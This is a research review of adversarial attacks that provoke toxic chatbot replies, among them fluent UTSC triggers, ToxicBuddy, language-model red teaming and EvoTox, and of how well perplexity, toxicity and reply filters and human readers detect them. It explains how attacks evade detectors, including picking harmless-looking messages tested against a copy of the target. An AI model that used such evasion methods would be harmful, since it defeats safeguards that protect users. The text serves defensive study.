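Xu and colleagues, and later Mehrabi and colleagues, found that toxic attacks work better. Two results from Si and colleagues seem to contradict this. On BlenderBot-small, non-toxic posts from /pol/ drew a larger number of toxic replies than toxic posts did (5.21% of all pairs against 3.17%). Among groups of similar posts, those with lower average query toxicity tended to have higher average reply toxicity. Si and colleagues took this to suggest that chatbots could respond more toxically to milder messages.

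The first result occurs simply because about 72% of the posts were non-toxic. The fair comparison is the share of toxic replies to each kind of post, which can be calculated from the percentages Si and colleagues published.

| Source of the posts | BlenderBot-small, after non-toxic posts | BlenderBot-small, after toxic posts | TwitterBot, after non-toxic posts | TwitterBot, after toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
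| 4chan, /pol/ | 7.3% | 11.3% | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Reddit, funny | 0.6% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| Reddit, movies | 0.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Reddit, politics | 1.2% | 6.5% | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| Reddit, world news | 0.8% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 10.9% |

Toxic posts were more likely than non-toxic ones to draw toxic replies in all ten comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 8. This agrees with Mehrabi and colleagues. But BlenderBot-small gave toxic replies to non-toxic posts from /pol/ more often than to toxic posts from any Reddit community, so the topic or style of a post can matter as much as its toxicity score.

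For the second result, Si and colleagues grouped only non-toxic posts that had already drawn a toxic reply. Within that sample, milder posts tended to draw more toxic replies. Because the sample leaves out the mild posts that drew a harmless reply, it can't show that a mild post is more likely to draw a toxic one. Training on the 25 groups with the mildest posts still improved the attack, raising the rate on TwitterBot from 23.47% to 31.70%, although training on the groups with the most toxic replies raised it further.

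Toxic wording helps on average, but an attacker can choose the messages that work best, whether or not they are toxic. Si and colleagues tested this indirectly with the sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. DialoGPT gave toxic replies to 1.10% of the toxic openings and 0.23% of the non-toxic ones, a nearly fivefold difference. ToxicBuddy's messages, which were chosen for their effect and were mostly non-toxic, drew toxic replies at least 8.27% of the time. Selecting messages for their effect made more difference here than toxic wording did.

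UTSC-3 has no such selection, so it is a poor test of how well a harmless attack can work. In a better test, the adversary would try out the candidates on its copy of the defender and, among the candidates below the toxicity threshold, send the one that gets the most toxic reply. The defender samples its replies at random, so the adversary would need several replies per candidate for a reliable estimate. Mehrabi and colleagues did not try this rule, and we can't infer how well it would work from UTSC-3's low success rate.

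### Questions written by a language model

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, did select for effect, and on a much larger scale. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher had no special training for conversation. It behaved like a chatbot because each conversation began with a written description of its role. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), that description included an aversion to offensive language.

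Gopher also wrote the attacks. Perez and colleagues first gave it the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and collected half a million questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them, or over 18,000. To make the questions more effective, the researchers tried adding successful questions to the heading as examples, training the question writer on successful questions, and using reinforcement learning, which rewards the writer when a question draws an offensive reply. The reinforcement learning also penalized the writer for straying from its original style. Questions drew offensive replies 13.9% of the time under the strongest penalty and 42.3% under the lightest.

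Perez and colleagues judged the texts with their own classifier, which takes the conversation into account, because they had found that Perspective API was inaccurate when it ignored earlier messages. At first, their classifier was too likely to rate opening messages as offensive, because people always spoke first in its training data and were more often offensive than the bots. Putting "Hello" in front of each question reduced the share of questions it classified as offensive by a factor of 3.5.

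Perez and colleagues also reported the percentages of harmless and offensive questions that drew offensive replies. The last two columns of the table follow from those percentages.

| Source of the questions | Offensive questions | Offensive replies, overall | Offensive replies to harmless questions | Offensive replies to offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, from the heading alone | 2.3% | 3.7% | 3% | 26% |
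| Gopher, with successful examples | 7.1% | 7.7% | 6% | 35% |
| Gopher, reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty | 13.5% | 13.9% | 10% | 39% |
| Crowdworkers (Xu and colleagues) | 35.6% | 11.7% | 5% | 24% |

(Perez and colleagues attribute the figures behind the third row to the version with the lightest penalty, but they add up only for the one with the strongest.)

In every row, offensive questions drew offensive replies about four to eight times as often as harmless ones. But Gopher wrote so few offensive questions that harmless ones accounted for most of the offensive replies, including 84% of those to questions it wrote from the heading alone. The crowdworkers relied much more on offensive questions, which produced about three quarters of the offensive replies they got.

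The version with the lightest penalty is the best evidence that an attack can work without toxic wording. Only 18.9% of its questions were offensive. Even if all of those drew offensive replies, another 23.4% of its questions would still be harmless ones that did the same. So at least 28% of the harmless questions worked, compared with 24% of the offensive questions from crowdworkers.

These questions had little variety, though. About 78% contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The chatbot tended to answer these with wishes to spy on people or get away with things. A developer could probably prevent most of these replies by correcting how the chatbot answers that one question. The version without reinforcement learning found a wider range of faults, but its questions were far less likely to succeed.

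Perez and colleagues also had Gopher play a user for up to eight turns, with instructions to provoke the chatbot subtly "without being too toxic". Offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on, and a reply was more likely to be offensive when more of the earlier replies had been. This suggests that an attacker could have less need for toxic wording once the chatbot's own toxic replies are in the history.

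### Newer models

Developers have since trained chatbots to refuse hostile requests, so openly toxic wording can be a disadvantage for an attacker. *TriEval* (2026) reports a small test in which four models from Meta, Mistral AI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic refused every adversarial prompt, including a request for a message telling someone they are worthless. All the prompts were openly hostile, so the test doesn't show how the models respond to harmless ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) has the same gap because it measures the toxicity of reasoning models only on 1,200 toxic prompts.

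Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared both kinds of prompt on seven open models. The prompts are unfinished sentences that the model must continue, not requests that it can refuse. The table shows the toxicity probability for two pairs of models. A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruct model is trained further to follow instructions.

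| Model | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Toxic prompts were much more effective than non-toxic ones for all seven models. Instruction training cut the effectiveness of non-toxic prompts by a factor of five to eight, but that of toxic prompts by less than half. For Llama, toxic prompts were about five times as effective as non-toxic ones before instruction training and 24 times as effective after it. If the same holds for chat, an attacker who wants to use harmless wording has a harder task with newer models than with DialoGPT. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu describe their measure both as an average score and as a frequency, so the percentages are better for comparing these models with each other than with the chatbots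 of 2022.

A low average toxicity rate can hide a few prompts that often lead to toxic text. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ran 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each through Llama 3.1 8B and a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. Most openings never led to a toxic continuation, and OLMo's overall rate was 0.6%. But one opening, "Then, and only then, do we suspect that Hillary might just be", led to toxic text in 19 of 100 runs on each model. Another, about a "band of merry Trump-", led to it in 27 of 100 runs on Llama and 3 of 100 on OLMo. Neither opening contains an offensive word, though both set up a jibe at a politician.

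For an attacker, the best prompt matters more than the average one. With a success rate of 0.6% per attempt, ten attempts have about a 6% chance of producing at least one toxic text. At 27%, the chance is about 96%. But an attacker who has found such a prompt on one model can't count on it working on another, as the gap between 27% and 3% shows.

Goethals and colleagues also hid parts of each prompt to find which words led to the toxic output. One prompt, about the news site Breitbart and the Confederate flag, led to toxic text in 9 of 100 Llama runs. Hiding the word "Under" at the start reduced that number to zero. A word with no toxic meaning can thus be necessary for a toxic result, so a defence that looks only for suspicious words in the input would miss it.

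*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) describes EvoTox, a newer automatic search that could find harmlessly worded prompts that draw toxic replies from models trained to avoid them. One language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt, a second model answers, and a classifier scores the toxicity of the answers to guide the next round. Like the reinforcement learning of Perez and colleagues, EvoTox optimises for toxicity in the reply and doesn't require the prompt to be toxic. Human evaluators rated the prompts' fluency, but a fluent prompt can still be offensive.

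Toxicity can also come from somewhere other than the user's latest message. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), language models playing social media users wrote few toxic replies by default, but toxic replies appeared once the models also received examples of a user's past comments. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested nine models on harmless tasks that involved harmful text, and translation was among the tasks most likely to produce harmful responses. In both cases the instruction is harmless but the input as a whole is not, so a check that reads all of the input could still find the cause.

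Both Goethals and colleagues and Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu tested only open models, none of which is among the most capable of 2026. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* found no substantial difference in toxicity between open and proprietary models. This gives some reason to expect similar behaviour from commercial chatbots of the same period, but not from later ones.

Reports from actual users are harder to interpret. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed 800 reviews, selected from 154,315 on the Google Play Store, about inappropriate behaviour by Replika, a companion chatbot. The complaints concern people who were using the product as intended. But the reviews don't include full conversations, so they can't be used to check whether the users' own messages were harmless, and the number of complaints doesn't measure how often harmless messages draw such replies.

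## Detection by software

Mehrabi and colleagues claim that their attacks "cannot be easily detected using anomaly detection techniques". They supported this with average perplexities but did not run a detector. A detector has to judge each message separately, so average perplexity is weak evidence of how often it would be right. Its accuracy also depends on whether it looks for odd text, insults or toxic replies.

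### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter flags messages whose perplexity, computed with a language model, exceeds a threshold $T$. Its hit rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary messages it flags. Raising $T$ lowers both rates. A filter that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

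The operator can choose $T$ without seeing any attacks. She scores a collection of ordinary messages, picks a false alarm rate she can accept, say 1%, and sets $T$ at the score that 1% of the messages exceed. The hit rate is then the fraction of attacks that score above $T$.

### Why short messages are hard to score

Most chat turns are short, and a single word can greatly change the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexities of three four-word sentences. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd", with a typo, scores 1,045. The paper uses these figures to argue that perplexity is a poor measure of imperceptibility. This is also a problem for perplexity filters, because the ordinary sentence "This film is good" scores nearly as high as the average UTSC-1 attack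 (about 160).

Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. The logarithm of a message's perplexity is the mean of $-\ln p$ over its $n$ tokens. If the tokens' values have a standard deviation of $s$ and are roughly independent, their mean has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$. For example, if $s = 3$, this is 1.1 for seven tokens and 0.3 for a hundred. Seven-token messages with a typical perplexity of 39 would then often score anywhere from 13 to 121, while hundred-token messages would mostly stay between 29 and 53.

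Some messages have no perplexity score. Alon and Kamfonas (*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, 2023) computed GPT-2 perplexities for 6,994 messages that people had sent to GPT-4. The calculation failed for one-word messages such as "yes", "ok", "thanks" and "continue", presumably because it usually scores only tokens that follow another token. They pointed out that these messages make sense only in the context of the conversation. A filter could therefore score each message as a continuation of the earlier turns.

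### What averages of 160 and 39 leave open

The average perplexity was about 160 for UTSC-1 attacks and about 39 for conversations without an attack. These averages alone don't show how many attacks a perplexity filter could catch. Suppose every ordinary message scored 39. If every attack scored 160, a threshold of 100 would separate them perfectly. If instead 95 of 100 attacks scored 39 and the other five scored 2,459, the average would still be 160, but a filter could catch only those five unless it also flagged every ordinary message.

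The truth is probably somewhere in between, with two overlapping distributions. As an invented example, let the logarithm of the perplexity follow a bell curve in each group, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with averages that match the published ones. The centres of the two curves are then $\ln(160/39) \approx 1.41$ apart. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the hit rate is

$$1 - \Phi\left(z_\alpha - \frac{1.41}{\sigma}\right),$$

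where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The table shows the hit rates for three values of $\sigma$.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Hit rate, $\sigma = 1$ | Hit rate, $\sigma = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 88% | 41% | 24% |
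| 10% | 94% | 55% | 37% |

With $\sigma = 1$, which is close to the noise estimated above for seven-token messages, the median score is 24 for ordinary messages and 97 for attacks. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 242, and only 18% of attacks score higher than that. If 100 of 100,000 messages were attacks, the filter would flag 18 attacks and 999 ordinary messages.

So the published averages could come from a filter that works fairly well or from one that is nearly useless. Mehrabi and colleagues had all the scores, so they could have settled this by reporting the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. It's also unclear whether the figure of 39 is based on whole conversations or single turns. Whole conversations are longer, so their scores would vary less and would understate how often an ordinary turn scores high.

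UTSC-1 is very likely harder to detect by perplexity than UAT-LM triggers or the gibberish from the original search. In the same example with $\sigma = 1$, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch about 99.9% of UAT-LM triggers, which had an average perplexity of about 10,000, and practically all the gibberish. The stronger claim, that software can't easily detect UTSC-1, may be true but hasn't been tested. UTSC-2 and UTSC-3 have no published perplexities.

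### Perplexity filters on larger models

Other researchers did run such filters, mostly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with requests it has been trained to refuse. Many of these tests used an attack that adds an optimised suffix to a harmful request. Like the search by Wallace and colleagues, the search for this suffix uses gradients and produces unreadable text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on five models with seven billion parameters or slightly fewer. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so none of those requests could trigger the filter by itself. The filter therefore detected the adversarial suffix, not the harmful intent. They also tried a version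 that splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any window scores too high, so that a long normal passage can't hide a short strange one.

The plain and windowed filters both flagged practically every attack, but they also flagged an average of 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions, respectively. The results depended heavily on the model. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of ordinary prompts on one model and 16% on another. Jain and colleagues called the method "heavy-handed" and considered it untenable to lose about one in ten legitimate queries. They suggested using a high score as a reason for further checks instead of refusing the message outright.

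Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. They generated 1,407 prompts with the suffix attack and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, while the attack prompts were long because each consisted of a complete request and a suffix. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, and its published scores imply at most one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts.

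This fix would probably not work for toxicity triggers. A six-token trigger is as short as the ordinary messages with very high scores, so length would not distinguish the two. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set because their perplexity was similar to that of regular text. UTSC-1 attacks resemble these jailbreaks more than they resemble the suffixes.

More recent evaluations agree that perplexity filtering depends on the attack being unreadable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested attacks hidden in emails that Google's Gemini models retrieve, and found that perplexity thresholds worked extremely well on attacks that people can't read but poorly on readable ones. The report also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model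 Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varies so much between texts that any single threshold produces many false alarms or many misses. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran a perplexity filter on jailbreaks in fluent English, and it detected none.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, applied ten jailbreak techniques to 1,879 harmful requests, including role-play templates, ciphers and translation into Zulu. They set a perplexity threshold of 106, intended to keep the false-alarm rate at about 1%. The filter caught 28.67% of the jailbreaks, the lowest rate among the three existing filters in that test. Yang and colleagues also computed an overall score,

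$$\sqrt{\text{hit rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})},$$

which was 45.83% for the perplexity filter. Solving for the false-alarm rate gives about 27%, far from the intended 1%. A likely reason is that the safe prompts used to set the threshold differed from the 2,000 in the test. A threshold of 106 is also below GPT-2's score for "This film is good", although scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

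Many newer filters are classifiers trained to recognise harmful prompts. The table compares their false-alarm rates with those of the perplexity filters. The figures for the bottom four filters come from *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which introduces the filter of the same name.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 6.3% | Jain and colleagues |
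| Perplexity in ten-token windows | 8.9% | Jain and colleagues |
| Perplexity with a threshold of 106 | about 27% (calculated) | Yang and colleagues |
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.2% | *GuardrailAgent* |
| GuardrailAgent | 1.6% | *GuardrailAgent* |
| PromptGuard | 0.6% | *GuardrailAgent* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% | *GuardrailAgent* |

The tests used different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still miss many attacks. An earlier version of Llama Guard caught only 57% of the jailbreaks in the test by Yang and colleagues.

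Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) observe in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that fluent attacks can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts. Their detector instead tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) throughout the user's message and compares it with the uncertainty on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every conversation. A running total grows while the uncertainty stays unusually high and falls back towards zero otherwise, so an isolated spike doesn't raise an alarm but a sustained rise does. The method is designed for suffixes at the end of a longer prompt. A seven-token chat turn in which only the first word is forced would give it little signal, and DialoGPT has no system prompt to calibrate on.

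### A toxicity filter on the user's message

A chatbot's operator could also score the toxicity of each incoming message. Mehrabi and colleagues didn't test this, but they published enough data to estimate how well it would work with Perspective API at a threshold of 0.5.

UTSC-1 attacks had an average score of 0.61 and a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the threshold lies 0.78 standard deviations below the average, and about 78% of the attacks exceed it. Because the published figures are rounded, this share could be anywhere from about 75% to 83%. Without the bell-curve assumption, the average and variance guarantee only that at least about three in ten exceed it. None of the UTSC-3 attacks would trigger the filter, since their highest score was 0.45.

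Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much against UTSC-3, whose attacks averaged 0.10. The Reddit comments that Si and colleagues sent to chatbots averaged higher, from 0.21 to 0.26 depending on the community. A filter strict enough to flag most UTSC-3 attacks would probably flag an even larger share of ordinary comments.

When choosing an utterance, the attacker therefore has to trade attack strength against the risk of detection. UTSC-1 is the strongest of the three rules and reads fluently, but a standard toxicity filter would flag most of its messages. UTSC-3 would pass the filter every time, but it is the weakest. An operator who ran a perplexity filter alongside the toxicity filter would stop nearly all the gibberish and most of the UTSC-1 attacks.

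The toxicity filter would also flag many people who aren't attacking anything. In the data from Si and colleagues, between 13% and 18% of the comments from the four Reddit communities scored 0.5 or more. That may be acceptable if the chatbot answers these messages more carefully, but not if it refuses to answer them.

The filter would also miss many of the messages that cause toxic replies. Between 38% and 62% of the forum posts that drew a toxic reply were themselves non-toxic, depending on the chatbot and the source of the posts. ToxicBuddy's success rate counts only messages that score below 0.5, so a filter with the same classifier and threshold would miss all of its successes.

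### Checking the reply

A filter on the chatbot's reply avoids the problem of detecting fluent triggers, because it doesn't depend on how the user worded the message. It also works when no one intended an attack. The chatbot has to generate the whole reply before the filter can check it, which takes computation and adds some delay, and a flagged reply needs a replacement.

Mehrabi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a classifier labeled the reply toxic, so a filter that uses the same classifier and threshold stops every successful attack by definition. A more informative test uses one classifier for the filter and another to determine whether the attack succeeded.

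They ran a test of this type with GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, using their word-hiding defence. After one round, the number of toxic replies fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but by only 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to the Safety classifier. The defence acts only on replies that Toxic-bert flags, and Toxic-bert is the least sensitive of the three, so many replies that the other two flag went through unchanged. A reply filter's success therefore depends heavily on the choice of toxicity classifier, although these figures also depend on how well the word-hiding worked.

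Si and colleagues tested a safety filter, like the one proposed by Xu and colleagues, against ToxicBuddy. It reduced the attack's success rate from 8.27% to 3.83% on DialoGPT, to 0.50% on BlenderBot-medium and to 1.23% on BlenderBot-large. The filter also made the chatbots considerably less useful.

Checking the reply as well as the prompt can add very little to jailbreak detection. *GuardrailAgent* reports that its filter detected 93.1% of jailbreaks on the model ChatGLM3-6B from the prompt alone, and 93.9% when it also examined the reply. Unlike a polite question that happens to draw an insult, a jailbreak prompt usually contains the harmful request in some form, so a good classifier has something to detect.

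## Judgement by people

A perplexity filter only measures how improbable a message is. A person can also wonder why anyone would write it, so people may notice attacks that software misses. Mehrabi and colleagues had people rate their attacks in a survey, and they took the results as further confirmation that the attacks are hard to perceive. But the survey measured how well the attacks read, and a fluent message can still strike people as an attack. Other researchers have measured how often people notice attacks, but in film reviews and similar texts rather than conversations.

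### The survey on Mechanical Turk

The survey ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers annotated each of 100 conversations with UAT triggers, 100 with UAT-LM triggers and 100 with UTSC-1 utterances, which makes 900 annotations in total. Each annotation covered four points:

- how fluent the attack was, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good);
- how relevant the attack was to the earlier utterances, on the same scale;
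- how coherent the whole conversation was, on the same scale;
- whether the reply to the attack was toxic, yes or no.

To get reliable answers, the researchers accepted only workers with the platform's "master" status, an approval rate above 85% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. They paid 30 cents per task and warned the workers that the conversations might contain toxic language.

UTSC-1 scored best on fluency, relevance and coherence. Workers mostly rated its fluency moderate or good, and they rated the gibberish very poorly on all three qualities. Mehrabi and colleagues chart the averages without printing the numbers, and they report no significance tests for them. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average over 100 conversations has a margin of error of at most 0.2. Chance can't explain the wide gap in fluency between UTSC-1 and the gibberish, but it could explain a narrow lead of UTSC-1 over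 UAT-LM.

### How far the workers agreed

Mehrabi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often the workers agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e},$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of workers who gave the same answer about the same conversation. $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected if the workers answered at random but used each answer as often as they really did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

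| Attack | Fluency | Relevance | Coherence | Toxicity of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| UAT-LM | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| UTSC-1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

On the toxicity question, about 20% of the workers' answers were "toxic", so two random answers would match with a probability of $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$. A kappa of 0.53 therefore means that about 85% of pairs agreed. Three workers judged each of the 100 conversations, so they split two to one on about 23 and agreed on the rest. Depending on how many of those 23 had two "toxic" answers, a majority found the reply toxic in 12 to 28 conversations.

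Mehrabi and colleagues call the agreement reasonable, which seems fair for such subjective questions. Fleiss' kappa also treats the three scores as unrelated categories, so a disagreement between 2 and 3 counts as much as one between 1 and 3. That probably makes the workers look more divided about fluency, relevance and coherence than they were.

The higher kappa for UTSC-1 (0.51, against 0.47 for UAT) doesn't show that the workers agreed more about its fluency than about UAT's gibberish. If nearly everyone gives gibberish the lowest score, chance agreement is high, and a few stray answers pull kappa down. Suppose 80% of the fluency scores for UAT were 1, 15% were 2 and 5% were 3. A kappa of 0.47 would then mean that 82% of pairs of scores agreed. If workers used all three scores equally often for UTSC-1, a kappa of 0.51 would mean that only 67% did.

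### What the ratings leave open

As the paper describes the survey, nobody asked the workers whether a turn looked like an attack or whether a program had written it. (The second question would have been of little use, because DialoGPT wrote both sides of every conversation.) A worker could give "racist cat" a good score for fluency and a moderate one for relevance, since the conversation was about cats, and still take it for a deliberate provocation.

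The workers also rated no conversations without an attack, so the scores for UTSC-1 can only be compared with those of worse attacks. An attack with an average fluency of 2.1 would blend in if ordinary DialoGPT turns averaged 2.2, but would stand out if they averaged 2.9. The missing comparison matters most for coherence, because that score covers the whole conversation. DialoGPT-small wrote most of it without any trigger, so a low score could come from the chatbot's usual flaws rather than the attack.

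The closest thing to a baseline is a second survey, in which workers rated the defender's replies under three defences. They rated the relevance of replies under the researchers' own word-hiding defence mostly moderate to good. DialoGPT wrote these replies itself and they contain no trigger, but it was answering an attack with a word missing, so they may read worse than its normal replies. The survey covered only 27 conversations per defence.

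Mehrabi and colleagues left UTSC-2 and UTSC-3 out of the survey because UTSC-1 was the strongest of the three. But UTSC-3 may well be the hardest for a person to notice, since its messages are the most harmless. The survey supports the claim that UTSC-1 reads better and fits the conversation better than a string of gibberish, but it doesn't estimate how many readers would miss the attack.

### Asking whether a text is natural

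Song and colleagues asked the question more directly when they tested NUTS, their method for finding fluent triggers with a text generator. They also used Mechanical Turk and collected five judgements per item.

In one task, workers saw a NUTS trigger next to a trigger from the original search and chose the more natural one. They preferred the NUTS trigger 77.78% of the time and the older one 10.93% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. When both triggers appeared before an ordinary text, the preference for NUTS fell to 61.16% and the preference for the older triggers rose to 21.69%. This is likely in part because neither kind of trigger relates to the text after it, so even a grammatical one can seem out of place.

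In the other task, workers saw one text at a time and decided whether it was natural. They made 1,125 judgements on the 225 texts of each kind.

| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text with a NUTS trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% | 5.24% |
| Ordinary text with an older trigger | 22.84% | 72.00% | 5.16% |
| Ordinary text alone | 83.11% | 14.40% | 2.49% |

Song and colleagues' results include a row for ordinary text, which the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues lacks. It shows that NUTS closed only about a third of the gap between the older triggers and real text. The share judged natural rose by 21 points but needed to rise another 39 to match the original texts. Song and colleagues rightly presented the result as evidence that attacks can be harder to detect than people had thought, but the judges still called half of the attacked texts unnatural.

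These percentages are less precise than the number of judgements suggests. Song and colleagues tested triggers of three lengths, apparently one per length for each of five labels, which would make only 15 triggers per method. A few unusually clumsy or smooth triggers could shift the results by several points.

### Spotting replaced words

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger survey on a different kind of attack, in which a program replaces some words of an existing text. They applied nine such attacks to reviews of films and businesses, each at most 50 words long. The 378 participants were 178 volunteers from LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and 200 people paid through the crowdsourcing site Prolific.

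The questionnaire first explained that a computer-altered text is one in which a program has replaced some words with others. Each participant then read five altered and five original texts in random order, never seeing both versions of the same text. For each text, they judged the sentiment, grammar and clarity of meaning, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They marked 21.43% of the originals as computer-altered, compared with the 60.33% of altered texts already mentioned. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5% to 68.5%, depending on the attack.

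In texts they had flagged, the participants also picked out 45.28% of the replaced words without knowing how many there were. When the researchers showed them other altered texts and told them exactly how many words had been replaced, they found 52.38%.

These results contradict smaller studies by the inventors of the attacks. The paper that introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, used two human judges, and several other papers used three. In the larger survey, participants flagged 61.5% of TextFooler's texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had been too optimistic about how often people would miss the attacks.

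### The sensitivity index

Judges flagged the NUTS triggers 50% of the time and the replaced words 60% of the time. This difference may not mean that the NUTS triggers are better hidden, because the participants in the second study, who judged the replaced words, also flagged more of the ordinary texts and may simply have been more suspicious. Comparing the studies requires a measure that combines the hit rate with the false-alarm rate.

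Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies such decisions, provides one. It assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of strangeness, which one can picture as a number. The numbers for ordinary texts form a bell curve, and those for attacks form another of the same width, further up the scale. The reader flags any text that seems stranger than some personal threshold. The sensitivity index $d'$ ("d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations:

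$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the function $\Phi$ from the perplexity-filter example. A more suspicious reader has a lower threshold, which raises $H$ and $F$ together and leaves $d'$ unchanged. A reader who can't tell the two kinds of text apart flags both equally often and has a $d'$ of 0.

For the NUTS triggers, $H$ is 0.5049 and $F$ is 0.1440. The inverse function turns these into 0.01 and −1.06, so $d'$ is 1.07. The table gives the results for both studies. Its last column is $\Phi(d'/2)$, the best accuracy a reader with that $d'$ could reach if half of the texts were attacks.

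| Texts | Attacks flagged | Ordinary texts flagged | $d'$ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, NUTS triggers | 50.5% | 14.4% | 1.07 | 70% |
| Song and colleagues, older triggers | 72.0% | 14.4% | 1.65 | 79% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, all nine attacks | 60.3% | 21.4% | 1.05 | 70% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, hardest attack to notice | 46.5% | 21.4% | 0.70 | 64% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, easiest attack to notice | 68.5% | 21.4% | 1.27 | 74% |

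So people found the NUTS triggers about as hard to notice as the replaced words, despite the ten-point difference in hit rates. The older triggers were clearly easier to notice, but they still fooled people more often than one might expect from phrases such as "drown soggy mixes soggy timeout". Some workers may have paid little attention, and others may have been lenient because the rest of the text was normal.

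The "not sure" answers make little difference. The table counts them as failures to flag a text. If they count as flags instead, the two values for Song and colleagues become 1.10 and 1.70. Both studies published rates for all participants together, which creates more uncertainty. Pooling people with different thresholds usually gives a lower $d'$ than the average person's, so individual readers were probably somewhat better than the table suggests.

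Participants who spoke English at a professional level flagged 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native or bilingual speakers and 54.8% for people with limited English. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the professional group as more accurate, but they don't report false-alarm rates for the three groups, so the professionals could just as well have been quicker to suspect any text, altered or not.

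The Mechanical Turk survey has the same gap. As an invented example, suppose workers gave 20% of the UTSC-1 attacks the lowest fluency score, and a moderator flagged every turn with that score. If 20% of ordinary turns also got it, $d'$ would be 0. If only 2% did, $d'$ would be 1.2, higher than for the NUTS triggers.

### Sense matters more than grammar

The participants in the larger survey also rated how clear each text was, from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear). The altered texts averaged 2.60 and the originals 3.44. The less clear an altered text was, the more often participants flagged it.

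| Clarity of the altered text | Flagged as computer-altered |
|---|---|
| 1 (not clear) | 86.8% |
| 2 (barely clear) | 75.7% |
| 3 (almost clear) | 56.7% |
| 4 (very clear) | 25.5% |

The altered texts rated clearest raised hardly more suspicion than the originals, which participants flagged 21.43% of the time. This comparison makes the attacks look slightly harder to notice than they are, because the figure for the originals includes unclear ones. Suspicion may also have come first and made a text seem less clear. Still, the share of texts flagged fell by 61 percentage points from the least clear to the clearest, which is a strong pattern.

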